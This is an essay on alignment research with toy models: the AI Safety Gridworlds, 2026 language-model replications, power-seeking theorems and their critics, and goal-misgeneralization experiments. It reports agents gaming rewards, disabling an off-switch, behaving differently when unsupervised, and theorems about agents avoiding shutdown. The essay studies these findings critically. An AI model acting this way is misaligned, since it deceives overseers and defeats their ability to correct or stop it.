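Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, both moved back and forth over an arrow instead of completing the course. In a garden where the agent earns points for each tomato plant that looks watered, both put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. Both also pushed a box into a position they could not move it back from.

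In the off-switch world, the agent's path to the goal crosses a cell that stops it half the time, unless it first detours to press a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. Earlier theory had predicted that Rainbow would be indifferent to interruption, because it learns the value of the best available actions even when something overrides its own choices. To get this result, however, the researchers had to change their implementation slightly so that Rainbow learned from the action that took place rather than the one it had chosen.

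The same property hurt Rainbow in another gridworld, where drinking a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route after the flask as if it would still control its moves. A variant that learned from its actual behaviour avoided the flask. In the gridworld with lava, both algorithms failed after the shift, with average scores of −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode.

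### Whether running a gridworld teaches anything

One participant in an online discussion among alignment researchers objected that nobody needs to run gridworlds this simple. Readers can work out what the agent will do from a description of the grid, so the description is enough to explain the off-switch problem. The critic wanted a more realistic human in the model, but not necessarily a three-dimensional world, which might have an equally simple solution. Under a standard formula for human error, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The critic thought that if this formula doesn't quickly break down in a toy model, the model is probably too simple to be informative. The off-switch game also fails this test, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the formula for their imperfect human.

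For the five worlds with a hidden score, the objection is largely right. Leike and colleagues wrote that they expected both algorithms to fail there, since neither had any mechanism for handling the problem. The objection is less convincing for the other four, one of which produced behavior that few readers would have predicted from its description. In that world, an opponent guesses which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. The best reply is to choose at random, but Rainbow cannot do so directly. It learned to walk into a wall repeatedly until one of its random exploratory moves pushed it left or right. This worked until the experimenters' schedule had made random moves rare.

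Leike and colleagues defend the simple worlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. They add that passing a set of tests does not prove that an algorithm is safe.

This defence gives gridworlds a different purpose from the superposition and grokking models. Researchers studied those models to learn what a network was doing, and anyone with a small computer could join in. A safety check is useful mainly to someone who has a proposed solution to test. Leike and colleagues also required solutions to be general, so an algorithm tuned by looking at the hidden scores would not count as progress. Because the problem was hard, outsiders could make few easy discoveries with gridworlds.

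### A benchmark for safe reinforcement learning

Outsiders adopted the gridworlds to some extent. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) puts them first in its list of benchmarks for single agents. None of the review's eight authors listed DeepMind as an employer, though two worked at universities in London, where DeepMind is based. *CRAX* (2026), a new benchmark for the same field, still cites the gridworlds paper. The format was never an obstacle, since gridworlds are among the most common environments in reinforcement learning, according to *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025).

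But this field usually works on a different problem. Gu and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as finding the policy π that solves

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where J is the expected reward, C is the expected cost of unsafe behaviour and b is the most cost that the designers will accept. Someone has to specify the cost and supply it during training. In the gridworlds with a hidden score, the agent never learns what the designers object to, and that was the point of hiding it. The review describes the absent supervisor as a world in which a supervised agent incurs costs for crossing the tile. That describes the rules accurately but omits the hidden score, without which crossing unsupervised would not be a fault.

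The review also suggests that a later benchmark, Safe Control Gym, may be more suitable for research on moving from simulations to real robots. So researchers in safe reinforcement learning accepted the gridworlds as one of several benchmarks, but mostly didn't take up the question about misspecified goals that had motivated them. The gridworlds spread more widely than the surprise explanation predicts for toys with obvious outcomes, but much less than the shared-training explanation predicts for trainable environments from a well-known laboratory.

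### Language models in the same worlds

In 2026, two studies tested language models in the gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed each grid as text to four models, listing the possible moves but not explaining the task or its dangers. The table shows average scores for two of the models, with the visible reward first and the hidden score second.

| World | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
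|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Off switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
| Boat race | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps between visible and hidden scores as evidence that the models exploit badly specified rewards without training on the task. The absent supervisor gridworld is weak evidence for this. The models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of its absence. Any agent that always takes the short path will show a gap of about 15 points, because the hidden score subtracts 30 points in the unsupervised half of the episodes.

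Some good scores were equally misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an excellent hidden score in the off-switch world, where it did not disable the interruption. But in its written reasoning, it misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect. After it entered the cell and could no longer move, it concluded that it had picked up the object.

The models were not told what the task was, which explains part of the results. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal in the boat race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

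Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximize the visible reward. Before training, the models had poor visible and hidden scores, with no comparable gap between the two. After training in the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over one arrow, while their hidden scores ended near 0. In the absent supervisor environment, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40 visible and 25 hidden points. An agent that always took the short path would average only 32 visible points, so this model had probably begun to avoid the tile when the supervisor was present. Its training stopped before it had settled on a policy.

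Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent these failures by rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves, and encouraging randomness in its output. None of these worked. They think the models are too competent at the start, so the models find a good shortcut at once and never try the alternatives. A different failure occurred on an island where the visible and hidden scores are the same. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, apparently because drowning ended the episode and lost them fewer points than wandering about.

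Gallego tested whether a language model could infer the hidden rules from very little feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played five of the gridworlds in three rounds of three episodes. After each round, the model saw its rewards and an unexplained warning for each dangerous step, then wrote itself rules for the next round. In the world with the box, Claude's median hidden score was 43, the best possible for a safe route, compared with 35 when it saw only its rewards. One of its rules was that approaching the box from the north was dangerous. When half of the safe steps also produced warnings, hidden scores fell by an average of 15 per cent across the five worlds, but by 59 per cent in the one with the absent supervisor.

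These warnings come from the hidden score, so Gallego's agents had help that the original ones lacked. The results only partly support Gallego's conclusion that a model becomes less safe when it reflects only on its rewards. In the boat race, Claude's median hidden score was 20 without reflection and −10 when it reflected on rewards alone. Its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which looks more like confusion than exploiting the reward. But with the absent supervisor, Gemini's median hidden score rose from 17 to 41 when it reflected on rewards alone.

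Çağatan and Zhao write that people had mostly discovered reward hacking in leading commercial models after the fact, and that such models are too expensive and too closed for controlled experiments. They returned to the gridworlds to reproduce, at lower cost, a problem already known from large systems. The confirmation explanation predicts this order of events, but two papers are little evidence. Çağatan and Zhao did their study in an AI safety research programme, and Gallego's paper appeared at a workshop. Çağatan and Zhao also leave it to future work to show that their results transfer to agents that write code or use tools.

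## Power-seeking theorems: a hand-specified model that reached a leading conference

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The theorems involve no training, but NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted them that year. The gridworlds came with trained agents, yet few outsiders took up the question behind them.

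In 2008, before the theorems, Steve Omohundro informally conjectured that very capable AI systems would try to gain power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the idea in a general form, now known as instrumental convergence. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that such worries project human drives onto machines.

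Alexander Turner also had an unexplained result from an earlier project, which had penalized an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. The penalty discouraged the agent from pushing a box permanently into a corner, although nobody had specified that the box mattered. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner recalled writing the theorem paper to find a formal explanation of why random goals should protect the things people care about.

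### One end state or three

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a hub, from which it can move to one of three end states, A, B and C. Shutdown is also an end state, and the agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows all the rewards and makes the best possible choice.

If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, only the four end states matter. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal for a quarter of reward functions and going to the hub is optimal for the rest.

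An impatient agent is different. Reinforcement learning researchers describe patience with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the next state, so shutdown and the hub are each better half the time. As γ approaches 1, the hub's share approaches three-quarters. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* works through a similar problem with candy, chocolate and a hug. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.)

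Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent does on average across reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward in s itself, because the agent can no longer influence it, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number, while the hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

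### Swapping the rewards

These figures depend on the random draw. If shutdown were the only state that ever had a reward, it would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore used a symmetry argument that works for any rewards. Take a reward function that favours shutdown, and swap shutdown's reward with that of each other end state in turn:

| Rewards | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice |
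|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Swapped with A | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Hub |
| Swapped with B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Hub |
| Swapped with C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Hub |

Shutdown has the reward of 10 in six of the 24 possible arrangements of these four rewards, and a state beyond the hub has it in the other 18.

The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Suppose the end states reachable through one choice include a relabelled copy of those reachable through the other. Swapping the labels turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Whatever the original rewards, at least as many arrangements of them therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This result applies to long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for every discount rate, but it requires the routes through the environment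 to match as well as the end states.

The theorem applies widely because programmers often represent shutdown or death as a single state that the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

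It is not true by definition, however, that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the state with more POWER is usually a detour.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its reward function. They also give every arrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

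### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

A year later, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), also at NeurIPS, dropped the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, X, to another, Y, if some swap turns every setting that makes it favour X into one that makes it favour Y. If n different swaps do this and no two produce the same setting, then at least n times as many arrangements favour Y as favour X.

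In the hub example, n is 3, so the ratio is three to one. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that the hub does at least as well as shutdown, and the paper left open whether more swaps would give a stronger result.

The theorem covers a wide range of retargetable agents, including some that nobody would describe as wanting power. A perfect maximizer is retargetable, and so is an agent that always picks the worst outcome, because swapping rewards changes which outcome is worst. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random also meets the definition, because it ends up beyond the hub three times in four. The definition excludes an agent that always shuts itself down.

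Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They reasoned about what known algorithms would do, without training any agents. The algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items could send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards sends it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that advanced ones will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

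In the same game, the conclusion depends on whether rewards attach to moves or to later outcomes. Suppose that the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards attach to moves, each move is best for a fifth of reward functions, so four-fifths of reward functions favour a move that leads to death. If rewards attach to what the player sees much later, most reward functions favour survival, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting by outcomes more useful and more worrying, but counting reward functions is not enough to establish which description fits a trained network.

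### What a count of reward functions can predict

One objection is that trained agents are not optimal. Turner and colleagues had raised it themselves, using the example of a lottery: some policy has a person buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the person has the power to win. They suggested measuring power by the best policy an agent knows. The theorem about retargetable agents largely removes this difficulty, but it assumes that training can be retargeted in the right way.

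A more serious objection is that counting the reward functions with some property reveals little about which goals training will produce. A participant in an online discussion gave the example of an agent that can end a game at any of a million steps, where each reward function rewards stopping at only one of them. At step 436, the agent does better by continuing under nearly all of these reward functions. A designer who wants the agent to stop there can still reward it for doing so, and the theorems give no reason to think that training would fail.

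Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, borrowed an argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against counting of this kind. Far more functions fit a network's training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, so if counting worked, networks should almost never generalize. For example, the training set of the transformer that learned to add modulo 113 left out about 8,900 pairs, each with 113 possible answers. More than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ functions agree with its training examples, and only one of them gets every other pair right. The network still learned to answer nearly all the left-out pairs correctly.

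Belrose and Pope were criticizing a different claim, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers. Some defenders of that claim reply that they count the settings of a network's parameters, not functions. This would be a better count, since many more settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one. Turner answers that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count this way. The power-seeking theorems have the same gap, because they count reward functions without modelling how a network acquires a goal.

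The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways to arrange the values so that they favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

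This is a good reply to the count, but it doesn't show that training will work. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent would learn enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is better evidence of what the model understands than of what a much more capable agent would do.

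### Keeping options open and taking power from people

Even an agent that keeps its options open need not take power from anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents will probably pursue power;
- they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

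The theorems are about shutdown and options, and they do not prove that agents would disempower humans. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. Turner and colleagues only "conjecture" that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. A critic pointed out online that an earlier version of the paper had presented resource acquisition as the result of a theorem.

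Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also seek POWER, as formally defined, for harmless aims. For example, an agent that wants to save whales seeks POWER if it puts itself in a better position to save them.

The "Dreamland" problem challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. With nine such states in the hub example, there would be twelve end states, and three-quarters of reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could easily make agents retire by adding these states. If a sensible agent would treat all nine states as one, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do,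 and shutdown's being a single state is little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

The second possibility is more damaging, because the result would then depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. An earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), also criticized the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Because the theorems cover every possible designer, they cannot account for one who is trying to avoid the problem.

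### Turner's change of mind

Turner initially drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In the abstract of a June 2022 thesis, Turner (2022) argued that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with people's. But in the 2021 interview, Turner had already doubted that maximizing an objective was a good way to describe the AI systems people want.

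Turner later reversed his position mainly because his view of reward changed. The 2021 paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. He came to argue that in most modern reinforcement learning, reward is a number that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network may learn to behave in ways that earned reward without trying to obtain it, just as a person can enjoy chess without wanting whatever brain signal reinforced the habit.

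In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and "practically irrelevant to alignment". In the harsher 2024 memo, Turner regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems, and joked about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments after writing two papers of them.

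Turner did not retract the mathematics. When introducing the 2022 paper, Turner called optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment but remained proud of the earlier work, and thought the new paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents. Turner still thought the theorems could be informative about an agent that plans toward an internal goal, if training produced one. The 2024 memo mainly concerns language models that learn from text and are then lightly trained on human feedback. When a commenter described a system trained for a very long time to achieve outcomes in a rich environment, Turner agreed that building one could be a very bad idea but did not agree that it would lead to disaster by default.

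### What NeurIPS accepted

NeurIPS made *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* a spotlight paper, a distinction it gives to a minority of the papers it accepts. This suggests that machine learning researchers don't ignore every toy model without training. The paper came from researchers at Oregon State, Mississippi State and Berkeley, so the name of a famous AI company cannot explain its success. No experiment on a large model had confirmed the theorems.

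NeurIPS lists the paper by Turner and colleagues with the keywords "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning". A reviewer could check the proofs, find the question interesting and recommend the paper without believing that future AI systems will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues made this easier by taking no position on when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Acceptance by NeurIPS is therefore evidence that reviewers thought the theorems worth studying, but much weaker evidence that they trusted the theorems as a guide to real AI systems. An alignment researcher warned at the time that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a leading conference accepted it.

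The formal version helped some readers. One told Turner that they had not understood the work on power-seeking until a paper gave precise definitions. This fits the norms explanation, although the definitions also added new content.

The work that most clearly builds on the theorems comes from a narrower group than the conference's audience. Thorstad lists three sets of follow-up theorems. One is in Turner's own paper with Tadepalli. Another is by Victoria Krakovna, who also worked on the AI Safety Gridworlds, and János Kramár. The third seems to be a mistake, since the reference leads to a 2020 handbook chapter on merging with AI by a different Turner. Philosophers have also taken up the subject. Dmitri Gallow used formal methods to examine which goals agents would share if one assumed little about their desires. Gallow found that they would tend to preserve their options, but not to seek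 power in any troubling sense.

It is unclear how much machine learning researchers outside alignment have used the theorems. A citation in a list of possible AI risks would not show that anyone had relied on the proofs. The shared-training explanation does not explain what a leading conference will publish, but it may still explain what other researchers build on. Krakovna and Kramár's follow-up, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studies trained agents, which the 2021 theorems left out.

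## Goal misgeneralization: an alignment idea accepted after it was shown in trained agents

Turner lost faith in the power-seeking theorems largely because training may give a network a goal other than its reward. Alignment researchers had described that possibility in 2019 without training any agents to demonstrate it. By 2022 a small group had demonstrated it in trained agents, and the conference ICML had published the result.

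### From inner alignment to goal misgeneralization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what would happen if gradient descent produced a network that searches for good plans. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses to rank plans its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues gave the name "inner alignment" to the task of making the two objectives agree. They compared training to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes decide to have no children.

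"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to do this.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the danger with an imagined maze. During training every door is red, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a door. It then faces mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent might go to the blue doors, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects, because seeking doors and seeking red objects both earned full reward in training. They did not predict which would happen and did not train an agent to find out.

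People soon used "inner alignment" both for the problem with learned search and for any case in which a system keeps its skills but not its objective. In a 2020 forum post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger reserved the term for learned search and called the wider problem objective robustness. One commenter still could not tell what it meant for a system to perform "well" on its own objective in unfamiliar conditions, and another expected no clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives.

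Lauro Langosco and Lee Sharkey used the wider term for their first experiments, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ICML listed that paper in 2021, presumably for a workshop, since it published the full version a year later. By then they had switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed. Langosco and colleagues explain that the new name avoids confusion with badly specified rewards, stresses the link to generalization and does not depend on a notion of optimization.

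### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Its makers had designed it to encourage agents to generalize. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

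The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently in ten training runs with different random starts.

In CoinRun, only the coin earned points, so the reward was correct throughout. The agents lost reward by behaving as they had learned to, whereas an agent in the gridworlds with a hidden score could behave badly and still collect its reward.

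Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy if the designers know which feature to vary. Even agents trained without it missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they did not ignore it completely.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were heading for the right-hand side or for the wall. Each agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest for positions beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, while the actor had learned to move right.

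Three more tasks produced similar failures:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Line in a maze | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

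The second task is close to the thought experiment with the red doors. This agent followed colour rather than shape, which the thought experiment could not have shown. In the first task, the experimenters also tried moving the cheese within a region near the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising. A little variation had been enough in CoinRun, but there the coin could appear anywhere in the level.

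### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent can also score badly because it no longer knows what to do. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through an environment. One treats it as an "agent" pursuing some goal R, and the other as a "device" following some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

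Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule before the path is seen. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

The test of the definition used a gridworld of 20 by 20 cells. An agent's goal was to reach a particular cell, while a device chose its next move only from what lay directly ahead of it. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability of the agent explanation was only 7 per cent.

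However, the experimenters scripted these paths themselves, so the test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly but leaves open whether it works on trained networks. They did not apply the formula to CoinRun and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They inferred the agent's goal in the games from its behaviour and from experiments such as the permeable wall.

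Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a wider definition that does not require reinforcement learning. They also required that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would make it succeed. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they count that as a failure of capability.

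### From booking flights to large language models

One of their examples needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that explain the past choices of a customer, Alice. Alice scores flights by subtracting 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to find weights that also subtract 5 for each stop, but add 1 for each unit of cost and 2 for flying at night. The table shows the scores for one of Alice's past choices and for a possible new one.

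| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

With either set of weights, the assistant would choose the non-stop flight from the first three, so Alice's past behaviour doesn't show which set matches her preferences. Given the new choice, the assistant books an expensive night flight that Alice would hate.

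This shows why the problem is possible. It gives no idea which goal a neural network would learn, and for that Shah and colleagues turned to trained systems:

| System | Training | New situation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that earns reward for apples and loses it to monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, nearly always with monsters present | Episodes of 200 steps, in which the monsters often die out | Keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples |
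| Agent that cuts trees and never stops learning | A long period in which it cuts too few trees | It has become skilled | Cuts down nearly all the trees and then earns almost nothing for a long time |
| Agent that visits coloured spheres in a set order | A partner that knows the order | A partner that takes a wrong order | Follows the partner, although it can observe its own losses |
| Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters | Ten example dialogues, each with two unknown numbers | A sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2 | Asks "What's 6?" before answering |

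The third case is the most convincing, because the researchers found the behaviour in an agent that others at DeepMind had built for a different purpose. The Gopher case is easier to dismiss, because every example in the prompt began with a question to the user and the model may have produced its own question by copying that format.

Shah and colleagues were unsure about a fifth case, in which the language model InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. Its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded answers like this one. If so, the problem was the feedback rather than how the model generalized from it.

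Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of the examples to show the effect, so the examples provide little evidence about how often it occurs. In an online discussion of the work, they added that they had tried many other set-ups without getting a clean result. For instance, a language model that summarized articles sometimes made up facts, but this looked like strange behaviour rather than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

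### Experiments on language models in 2026

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes what it calls a language-model instance of the problem in CoinRun. Researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by their position, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of data absent from their training.

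In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a generalization failure that lost knowledge cannot explain. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly if the question is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model learned to play each about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

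In one variation, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct answer. Training on one label again made the model worse on the other.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies πᵢ with adjustable weights wᵢ:

π = Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ.

In this idealized model, training provably drives the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward to zero. If several policies earn the maximum, the one that starts with the most weight gains on the others, so training is not neutral between two goals that earn the same reward.

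But the experimenters had put both characters into the model themselves, so the result is close to what Morgan calls built-in justification. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is artificial and may not resemble natural failures. They present it as proof that such failures are possible and as a way to test methods of predicting them.

Some researchers now apply the idea of goal misgeneralization more loosely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places it in the same line of research as emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, starts to misbehave much more broadly. In emergent misalignment, it is less clear that the model is competently pursuing any one goal.

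### Is it only distribution shift?

Machine learning researchers knew long before 2021 that networks fail when test conditions differ from training conditions, a problem they call distribution shift. They also knew that networks rely on accidental clues. One skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another classifier, trained on pictures of wolves that all had snow in them, learned to detect snow. A sceptic can say that the CoinRun agents relied on the right-hand side of the screen in the same way.

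Shah and colleagues accept most of this. They call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness and reinterpret the ruler and the snow as examples of it. But they argue that the subproblem deserves its own name because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. The agent that followed a misleading partner got a large negative score, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

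Separating failures of goals from failures of capabilities is useful for agents, because they can use their skills to reach very bad situations. There is less reason to do it for classifiers. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because goals and capabilities are hard to separate in a system that only labels its inputs. If detecting snow counts as a classifier's goal, goal misgeneralization covers much of what researchers already called shortcut learning.

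The distinction has nevertheless changed what some experimenters measure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. The experimenters recorded how well agents did on the intended reward and also on the substitute goal, which was never used in training. Agents that had lost their skills would have done badly on both, but many that scored low on the intended reward still did well on the substitute goal.

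*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the split between capabilities and goals as "a sensible abstraction" of behaviour, but says that its own work does not rest on it.

### Does it help to say that an agent has a goal?

A second group of critics doubts that the word "goal" applies. A CoinRun agent that always runs right may not be an optimizer, and the experiments do not show that it compares plans. Langosco and colleagues agree that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Shah and colleagues likewise use "goal" only to mean that a system's behaviour looks like a solution to some task. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

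A goal in this sense summarises an agent's behaviour, and it is useful if it predicts something new. Early evidence that it could was mixed. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was "often inexplicable". The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic favoured different things, is also hard to describe with a single goal.

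Brown and Young (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Next they put every agent in mazes with two objects, where nothing in training had determined how it should choose, and recorded which object it reached first. They used all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects.

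For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

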